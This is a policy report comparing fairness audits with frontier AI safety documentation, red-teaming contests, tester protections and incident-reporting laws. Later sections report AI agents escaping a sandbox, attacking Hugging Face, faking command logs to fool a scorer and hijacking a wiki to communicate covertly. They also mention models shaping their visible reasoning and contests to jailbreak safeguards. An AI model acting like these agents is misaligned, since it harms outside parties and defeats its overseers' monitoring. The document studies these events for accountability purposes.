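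Google, whose researchers led the original proposal, has kept the name "model card". But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, describes the purpose of such cards as giving essential information, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, without mentioning results by group. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) did include more about training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards, which moved it somewhat closer to the 2018 form.

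The separate report on Gemini 3 Pro is much more explicit about how Google DeepMind decided what to test. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company looked for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker enough help to cause additional severe harm. It drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgment, and acknowledged that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. A fairness report could similarly explain why the company tested for some biases and not others. Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework behind these reports since May 2024, so a reader comparing two models should check whether the rules changed between their reports.

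### "Bias" as political even-handedness

In these documents, material on "bias" may be something other than a fairness audit. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". The company wants Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. It built an automated test for this and ran it on six models with thousands of prompts.

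This test checks whether a model treats political viewpoints equally, but not whether it treats people equally, as a fairness audit does. A model could write equally good essays for and against immigration and still rate a résumé lower because of the name at the top. Federal employment law prohibits discrimination by race and sex, but not by political opinion, so a good score for even-handedness would do little to help an employer defend a hiring tool. Both tests change one thing in a prompt and compare the replies, so they could use similar software.

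Anthropic still runs the stereotype benchmark, so the newer meaning has not replaced the older one. However, the summary of the Opus 5.5 card reports results only for politics and elections. Developers also have a commercial reason to emphasize political neutrality, because a July 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models.

### Documents that the law requires

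Several laws now require documents that developers used to publish voluntarily. California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect their model weights.

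When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, supported languages and release date. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law lets developers put all this in a system card. It makes two parts of the old model card compulsory, the basic facts and the intended uses, and adds catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require results by group.

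How useful these documents are will depend partly on how California applies the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while the government checks their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so a vague standard in California could spread.

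The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has separate chapters on transparency and on safety. Under the transparency chapter, developers fill in a documentation form on the model's design, uses and training data, including any methods they used to detect biases in that data. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the AI Office a report on systemic risks, with their reasons for considering the release acceptable, but the public may get only a summary.

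The technical file for a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, is closest to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. The AI Act requires it to cover potentially discriminatory impacts and the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. This duty starts in December 2027 for hiring tools. Authorities can request the file, but rejected applicants have no right to read it. Employers who use the tool get instructions, which must include its performance for particular groups where appropriate.

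| Document | Who can read it | Use to a bias auditor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and transparency report | The public, with some redactions | Background on the model and its intended uses |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Little |
| EU model documentation form | The AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model get part of it | Methods for finding bias in training data, for those allowed to see them |
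| EU safety and security report | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Useful if the developer treated discrimination as a systemic risk |
| EU technical file for a high-risk system | National authorities | Direct evidence on accuracy by group |

A bias auditor can use a document written about catastrophic risk to plan an audit, but rarely to replace one. Suppose someone is auditing a résumé-screening tool built on Claude Fable 5.1. According to the system card, Fable and Mythos have different safeguards, so the auditor needs to test Fable itself, as the employer would use it. Anthropic also notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, which is a reason to include résumés from people who write in their second language or list foreign qualifications. The model is also unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic reports this because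 it could make misbehavior harder to monitor, but it is also another reason for the auditor not to rely on that reasoning.

The auditor could not use any of this to find out how many women the tool rejects. The reverse problem is worse, because a hiring tool's technical file would contain almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help with a weapon.

The two kinds of document also need different rules on secrecy. SB 53 allows a developer to redact information to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Public safety is a good reason to redact a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, but hardly ever a reason to redact an impact ratio. A single rule that allowed enough secrecy for weapons research would also let employers hide ordinary fairness results, so legislators who want to combine the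 documents should set separate redaction rules for each kind of information.

### Standard forms for describing a test

A score means little unless readers know who ran the test and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds no established standard for reporting this context and proposes a checklist for all types of assessment. The checklist covers the auditor's identity, the evaluation's scope and methods, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process and any review of the findings.

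METR already answers many of these questions in its summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card. It discloses the payment and editing terms and states that it had access through an interface, plus some information from Anthropic. The summary gives METR's view as of September 23, but the card came out on November 9. Between those dates, METR finished its broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and it directs readers to that assessment. Without the date and the access terms, a reader might mistake the earlier findings for METR's latest and best-informed view.

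The same checklist would have helped readers of New York's bias audits, who often couldn't tell whose data the auditor had used. Each field would still need some entries of its own. A bias audit should state which groups it compares and how many people's race or sex is unknown. A capability evaluation should state the token budget, the tools and whether the model still had its safeguards.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further by linking the written report to test-run data and information about the benchmark. It can also show different versions to different readers, so an employer might see a short explanation while an auditor sees the full settings. It includes a tool that continuously monitors what developers report, which could eventually replace occasional studies like Reuel and colleagues'. But its designers chose a permissive standard over a prescriptive checklist, which should make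 the system easier to adopt but also make it easier for companies to leave out the information they least want to explain.

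## Red-teaming exercises: public contests, expert testing and legal protection for testers

A system card reports the tests that a developer chose to run, while red-teaming lets other people try things the developer may not have thought of. Organizers have used red-teaming to look for both bias and dangerous behavior, usually through contests or through bounties, which pay people for what they find. Both formats come from computer security.

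### Twitter's bias bounty and the DEF CON contest

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to keep white faces in previews more often than Black ones. The company confirmed a small difference and largely stopped cropping photos automatically. In the summer of 2021, it published its cropping code and offered prizes of up to $3,500 to people who could show other harms. It announced the winners at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas.

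Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize. He generated artificial faces and altered each one step by step so that the model would rate it as more worth showing. The faces tended to become younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that the model was biased against people with white hair and in favor of Latin script over Arabic. Because the code was public, entrants could run the model as often as they liked and didn't need an account that Twitter could suspend.

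The 2023 convention hosted a much larger contest that covered both bias and security. In 50-minute sessions, about 2,200 people tried to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave. The 21 tasks ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to eliciting stereotypes about a demographic group. Participants succeeded in about 15% of some 17,000 conversations. One of the organizers was Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Rumman Chowdhury, whose team at Twitter had run the bias bounty.

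A tester needs only one transcript to prove that the model can leak the credit card number. One transcript is also enough to prove that the model can write a stereotype about women, but not that it treats women worse than men. To prove that, the tester would have to make the same request about men and repeat the comparison many times, and 50 minutes is not long enough to do this by hand.

### Local knowledge in Singapore, harmless stand-ins at NIST

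In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator worked with Humane Intelligence on a challenge that dealt only with bias. Fifty-four specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four language models in person, and more than 300 other people took part online. They wrote prompts in English and in their own languages, and annotators who knew the relevant country checked whether a reply was biased there.

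Most of the successful attempts were in regional languages. This doesn't prove that the models were more biased in those languages, because the count also depends on how many attempts people made in each. But a team that tested only in English, or that didn't recognize local stereotypes, would have missed a lot.

The US standards institute, NIST, tried a different design in the pilot of its ARIA program (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), launched in 2024. ARIA combines standard tests, red-teaming and field testing, in which people use an application much as they normally would. One application in the pilot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. The plot was a harmless substitute for secret information, so NIST could use ordinary testers and discuss the results openly. Weapons evaluators could use the same method to study whether safeguards leak information, but not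 whether a model contains dangerous information.

ARIA also supported an event in October 2024 where a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking four AI systems. Wired reported in 2025 that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that the government had not published the results.

### Testing safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Weapons-related red-teaming doesn't always require biologists. Anthropic tested an early version of its weapons classifiers by inviting experienced red-teamers to look for a single method that would get a model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none fully succeeded. That version also refused many harmless questions, which made it easier to defend. In February 2025 the company opened a more usable version to public testing, with eight questions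 about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, and one of them used a single method for every question.

These testers needed to be good at getting around safeguards but didn't need to know chemistry. Expertise is essential for judging whether an answer would really help an attacker, as in the 16-hour exercises Anthropic ran with biologists. A company can therefore let the public attack a safeguard while keeping the grading criteria and the successful answers private.

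Government specialists have done similar work on cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them access to models, and the specialists found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. In 2025, for example, NIST's AI center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attack that combined them took over the agent about half the time.

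| Exercise | Testers | Who judged success | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone who entered | A panel with a published scoring rubric | Little to fix, because Twitter had already largely dropped the tool |
| DEF CON, 2023 | About 2,200 convention visitors | Human graders | The public results hid the models' names, so outsiders could not check for fixes |
| Singapore, 2024 | 54 specialists in person and over 300 people online | Annotators who knew each country | A public report that developers can use to build new tests |
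| Anthropic's public test, 2025 | 339 volunteers | Mostly automatic grading | Anthropic paid $55,000 to the winners |
| NIST and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Government specialists | The testers and OpenAI | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day |

We can't use the success rates to rank these systems, because the DEF CON figure counts conversations, Anthropic's counts people, and the ChatGPT Agent figure describes one attack that already worked. A low rate per attempt can also be misleading. In a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and a little over 3% succeeded. At 3%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of at least one success is what matters for a weapons safeguard, because one may be enough. For bias, it is more useful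 to know how often ordinary users get unequal treatment, which a contest can't measure because its participants are trying to cause failures.

### Ordinary users as judges of bias

When many people can find biases, someone has to decide which ones to investigate first. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave that job to the public. They first had a language model play characters of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters per group, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They kept situations where the groups' choices differed by a statistically significant amount. From 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, they found 506 cases, such as a difference in whether characters ordered something online or in person.

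Some cases are probably due to chance, because the researchers allowed up to three further attempts when a combination showed no difference. With four attempts at the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased model would show a significant difference at least once up to about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). That would produce up to about 150 false cases out of 804, far fewer than 506, so most of the cases are probably real. But Alexander and colleagues say the search was designed to find biases and can't show how common they are.

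The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases from a balanced set of 306 and asked which case in each pair more deserved a review. Across 8,010 choices, a case about a job interview ranked highest and one about bedtime reading ranked lowest. Participants gave priority to cases with high stakes or broad relevance and to those in which every character from a group made the same choice, while the size of the gap mattered less. Auditors who rank findings only by impact ratio would therefore set different priorities from the public.

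The participants also noticed things an expert might have missed. One objected that in a scenario about a fishing tournament, the Native American characters seemed less sociable than the Hispanic ones. But participants didn't always criticize familiar stereotypes. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren on meeting a stranger, one participant thought the model was portraying women as overly fearful, while another found the behavior realistic. A varied group of participants is good at raising concerns, but their votes shouldn't decide which stereotypes are acceptable.

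Alexander and colleagues published all their cases, so other researchers can rerun them on new models. A team that found a reliable way to get help with a pathogen could not responsibly publish its cases. The same software can run contests on both kinds of risk, record the conversations and send them to judges. Microsoft's red team, for example, has released PyRIT, an open-source framework for this sort of work. But the access rules need to differ, because a bias contest benefits from open registration and public prompts, while a weapons contest needs identity checks for anyone who sees successful answers.

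Fairness audits and dangerous-capability evaluations can only partly share a severity scale. A common scale could record how many people a flaw affects, how easily someone can reproduce it and how serious the harm is. But no scoring rubric resolves how to weigh a small disadvantage for millions of job applicants against a tiny chance of mass death.

### Where to send a flaw

A tester who finds a problem has to tell someone who can fix it, and computer security has established procedures for this. At a workshop summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described his own process for AI flaws as roughly "write research paper, upload". A flaw in a model can also affect every company that builds on it, and it is often unclear which of them the tester should tell.

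In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws, company disclosure programs that accept more than security bugs, and a center to pass reports on to everyone affected. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned much of this proposal into software. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The systems collected from seven to 53 pieces of information. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organizations. Several accepted only security vulnerabilities, so a tester could not have used them to report evidence of bias.

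FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw. It works like this:

1. The reporter answers a few questions that classify the problem.
2. The form shows further questions that depend on those answers. Only six fields are compulsory.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other systems can read.
4. The reporter downloads it or chooses to send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once.

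Developers told the researchers that they need more than a model's name to investigate a flaw. They also need the version, how the person accessed it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the location. The same details are needed for a biased résumé screener and a failed weapons safeguard. A bias report would also need to include which groups the tester compared and how many times.

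Sending one report to many places is convenient when the flaw involves bias but risky when it involves weapons, because each copy could leak a working method. A similar problem already arises with the form when testers find images of child sexual abuse, which they must not attach as evidence because possessing them can be illegal whatever the person's intentions. Only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance on this, and FLARE-AI adds some. It could treat dangerous biological details in the same way, by telling everyone that a flaw exists but giving the evidence only to the developer and a vetted coordinator.

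### Company promises not to punish testers

The people most likely to find flaws may break a company's rules by looking for them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of service generally banned attempts to get around safeguards or produce hateful content, with no clear exception for research. The paper reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images was suspended repeatedly and lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

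A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action or account suspension. Some companies already had one, but it covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Bias testers and anyone testing weapons safeguards without an invitation therefore had less protection than people looking for security bugs. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith.

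Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments to researchers. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy and waives the terms of service that would forbid their work. In a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts and lets them appeal mistaken suspensions. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

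The difficulty is telling researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, universities or nonprofits could approve people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals afterwards. Advance approval seems better suited to weapons testing, where a mistake can't be undone. Appeals should usually be enough for bias testing, because an unvetted tester who sends a chatbot 2,000 invented résumés does little harm.

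OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although the limits were unclear. In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that other companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. It covers AI safety and unexpected behavior as well as security, so it could in principle protect a bias audit, but only if the company has chosen to adopt it.

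The leading developers have kept tighter control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network and commissions their work, which takes some of them only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects testing whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability, and limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. That limit makes sense for a security bug, which one demonstration can prove, but it suits a fairness audit badly because one suspicious reply doesn't prove bias.

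Brundage and colleagues recommend limiting safe harbors to auditors who follow established best practices, so that victims still have someone to hold liable. This would work for accredited firms, but less well for the artist who discovered Midjourney's problem or for a job applicant who submits the same résumé under another name.

### Discrimination testing after Sandvig v. Barr

Testers depend less on company promises if the law already protects them. The main US case on this concerned fairness audits, which often require inventing people, though many websites forbid false information. In 2016 a group of academics, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, sued the federal government. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers to see whether hiring websites treated them differently by race or sex, but feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a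 crime to access a computer without authorization.

In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a public website's terms of service does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since the plaintiffs' planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected it. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but the Supreme Court narrowed the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* the next year. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

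A researcher who sends paired job applications to a chatbot through an ordinary account is now fairly safe from prosecution under this law. Someone who defeats a safeguard is less clearly protected, because the 2022 policy refers to security flaws. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Stanford HAI reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, similarly said that laws need to cover testing for bias and discrimination explicitly. He added that real examples of research abandoned out of fear would help persuade legislators.

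None of this prevents a civil lawsuit or a suspended account. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the company argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. A company's safe harbor also can't protect anyone from criminal law, and in some places it can be illegal to make a model produce certain content, even as a test.

### The copyright exemption for AI research

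Another possible obstacle is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and supporters broadened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which includes studying sexually explicit and copyright-infringing output.

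The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics argued in a letter that such research suffers because it lacks the legal protection that security research has (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). Opponents called the request for an exemption from section 1201 premature and so broad that it could affect products such as Blu-ray players. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the research, but that certain prompts might count as getting around a technical measure.

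The Librarian rejected the request in October 2024. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the problems researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption from section 1201 would not solve them. A company could still close a researcher's account. The Librarian acknowledged that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. A Copyright Office official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research.

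The Hacking Policy Council considered this a partial victory. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the council had wanted confirmation that common research techniques don't violate section 1201 and believed the rule provided it. That reading is reasonable, but a cautious university lawyer might still prefer an explicit exemption, especially since another federal agency had doubts about some prompts.

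The next round is under way. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed on October 28, 2026 to renew every existing exemption for which it had received a petition, except one on medical device repair. The security-research exemption is among those up for renewal. The office has sorted the other requests into ten classes and will take comments from supporters until December 7 and replies until March 22, 2027. The new exemptions will take effect in October 2027, so until then people who test AI for bias will have no exemption of their own.

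## Incident records: what is counted and what must be reported

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, whereas a tester's flaw report describes something a system could do wrong. Some governments now require companies to file incident reports. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. The EU's definition of a reportable incident can include discrimination, but the three state laws cover only catastrophic risk and loss of control.

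### Definitions and deadlines

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

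California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
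- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred. Legislators narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The deception clause is easy to overlook, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) left it out of its list.

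Illinois uses the same four categories, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It also covered a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments. These brought the act, including most of its definition of an incident, close to California's law.

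| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | In practice December 2027 for hiring tools |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Already applies |
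| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General; police or another safety authority in the 24-hour cases | January 2027 |

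*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start date of the reporting duty for high-risk systems. But the rules on hiring tools have been postponed until December 2027, so reporting will presumably have to wait until then.

The European Commission has issued separate guidance for systems and for models. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version of the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. The draft excludes general-purpose models, for which the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The AI Office's 2026 answers to common questions also cover incident reporting, and describe informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's preferred first step (Wilson Sonsini,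 2026).

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose an employer finds that its hiring tool selects 30% of applicants under 40 and 21% of older ones. An EU directive adopted in 2000 prohibits age discrimination in employment, so this difference could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. The closest example in the Commission's draft guidance is discriminatory loan approvals, which A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes as reportable. Once the rules on hiring tools apply, the tool's vendor would have to report such a breach to a national authority.

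The vendor may not know about it, though, because the employer has the records. The AI Act therefore requires an employer who identifies a serious incident to inform the vendor and the authorities. But someone still has to identify the incident, and a gap of nine percentage points isn't necessarily unlawful, since an employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages older people. A company knows at once that it has to report a death, but for a gap like this it needs a statistical analysis and then a legal opinion, and it could reasonably argue that the 15-day reporting period doesn't start until it has both.

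Just collecting enough data can take months. An employer that gets 20 applications a month from older people, and at least as many from younger ones, would need about nine months to get the roughly 180 applications per group needed for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

A second reporting route is already open if the tool runs on a frontier model. The same definition of a serious incident applies to developers of models with systemic risk, so a developer whose model caused the discrimination would in principle have to report it to the AI Office. In practice the developer would rarely find out, because it doesn't see who applied or who got an interview.

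None of the three state laws would require a report, because a biased rejection doesn't cause bodily injury and can't meet the threshold for catastrophic risk. The closest American equivalent was Colorado's repealed 2024 AI law, which would have required companies to tell the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering algorithmic discrimination. An American employer who finds such a gap may face a discrimination suit but has no duty under these laws to tell a regulator.

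### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

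Most of the definition clearly didn't apply. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome to the law's express exclusion of the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Goyal and colleagues also describe the law as limited to behavior outside an evaluation. But the exclusion appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking and had not asked the agents to fake records of their commands or try to fool the scoring software.

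A regulator could therefore have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. The remaining question would have been whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgment. About 700 agents attacking an outside company seems like decent evidence of that, but OpenAI could have answered that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. Illinois uses the same wording, so the same doubt would arise there, and its shorter deadline makes no difference if the developer decides it has nothing to report. New York's original text would have fit better, because the agents were doing something no user had requested. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

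The AI Act did better. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and lists cyberattacks as an example. The Act's preamble also refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*), which suggests that harm during testing can count.

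However, Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Act's exemption for research is one likely gap. OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act didn't apply if the incident had involved only its internal prototype and not the public GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reports below the threshold

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows how unclear the EU threshold is. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. OpenAI filed an incident report, which a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The spokesperson would not say when it had arrived. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died, infrastructure kept working and no published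 account describes a breach of fundamental rights. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, also from September, reported that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

Companies might report more freely if doing so carried less risk. The Code of Practice says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also refers to "near misses", a category not found in the AI Act, which are events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. Hennis found the term in three places. Developers must consider near misses when identifying systemic risks, and near misses can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. But this information mostly stays with the developer, so outsiders will see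 little of it.

California could also lower its threshold. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate models. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Monitoring takes a lot of engineering and computing, and one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could help OpenAI by hindering competitors. Even so, a duty to report break-ins is of little use if developers don't have to look for them. The same is true of a duty to report discrimination when employers never calculate their selection rates.

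### Voluntary databases

Two public records cover both kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects news stories and other public reports that people submit. Its editors group reports about the same event. The database accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find and classify incidents in news from around the world.

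The OECD's definition of an incident resembles the EU's. It includes injury, disruption of infrastructure, breaches of human rights and harm to property, so both the biased hiring tool and the Hugging Face attack would count. The OECD also defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which can cover near misses. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. In its draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission aims to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

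To compare discrimination with security harms, researchers have to sort incident entries by type. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to assign entries from the AI Incident Database to seven areas of risk and rate the severity of each harm. One area, "discrimination and toxicity", includes both biased hiring tools and chatbots that produce hate speech, so a fairness auditor can't treat its share of incidents as the share involving unequal treatment.

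Security incidents are also hard to classify. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue and later attributed it to misaligned behavior. A coder might therefore classify it as a security incident based on the July account, but as a failure of the AI system itself based on the September account. If every rogue-agent case were reclassified this way, the share of security incidents would fall even though the events themselves hadn't changed.

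Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. A tool that unfairly rejects 900 women in a year is one incident, if it is recorded at all, and so is a single faked video. Severity ratings only partly correct for this, because they usually describe the worst harm in an entry better than the total of many small harms.

### What the records miss

These databases record discrimination when someone can point to an event. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup used software in 2020 that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant exposed this by reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

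That test worked because the software followed a fixed rule. Suppose someone sends the same two applications to the tool that selects 30% of younger applicants and 21% of older ones, and it decides on each independently. The chance that both get the same answer is 62%. The chance that only the younger version succeeds is 24% (0.30 × 0.79), and the chance that only the older one does is 15% (0.21 × 0.70). One pair of applications therefore gives almost no information about a tool whose bias is statistical, and a journalist or database editor would have no event to record.

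Near misses are also hard to see because they happen inside companies. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other failures to control its agents, under public nuisance and unfair competition law. According to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but disclosed only 27 incidents. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, instead describes at least 80 undisclosed incidents. If the allegations are correct, the public knew about roughly a third of the cases by the first account and about a quarter (27 out of 107) by the second.

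Even a company may not have a full count of its own models' incidents. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one of the four it eventually found, and Anthropic reported the results of that search only after OpenAI's disclosure. A database would show a burst of incidents in the summer of 2026, partly because companies were searching their records for the first time.

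These effects can reverse a comparison between the two kinds of harm. Let N be the true number of incidents of each kind, and let v be the fraction that becomes public. The share of discrimination in the record is then

N₁v₁ / (N₁v₁ + N₂v₂)

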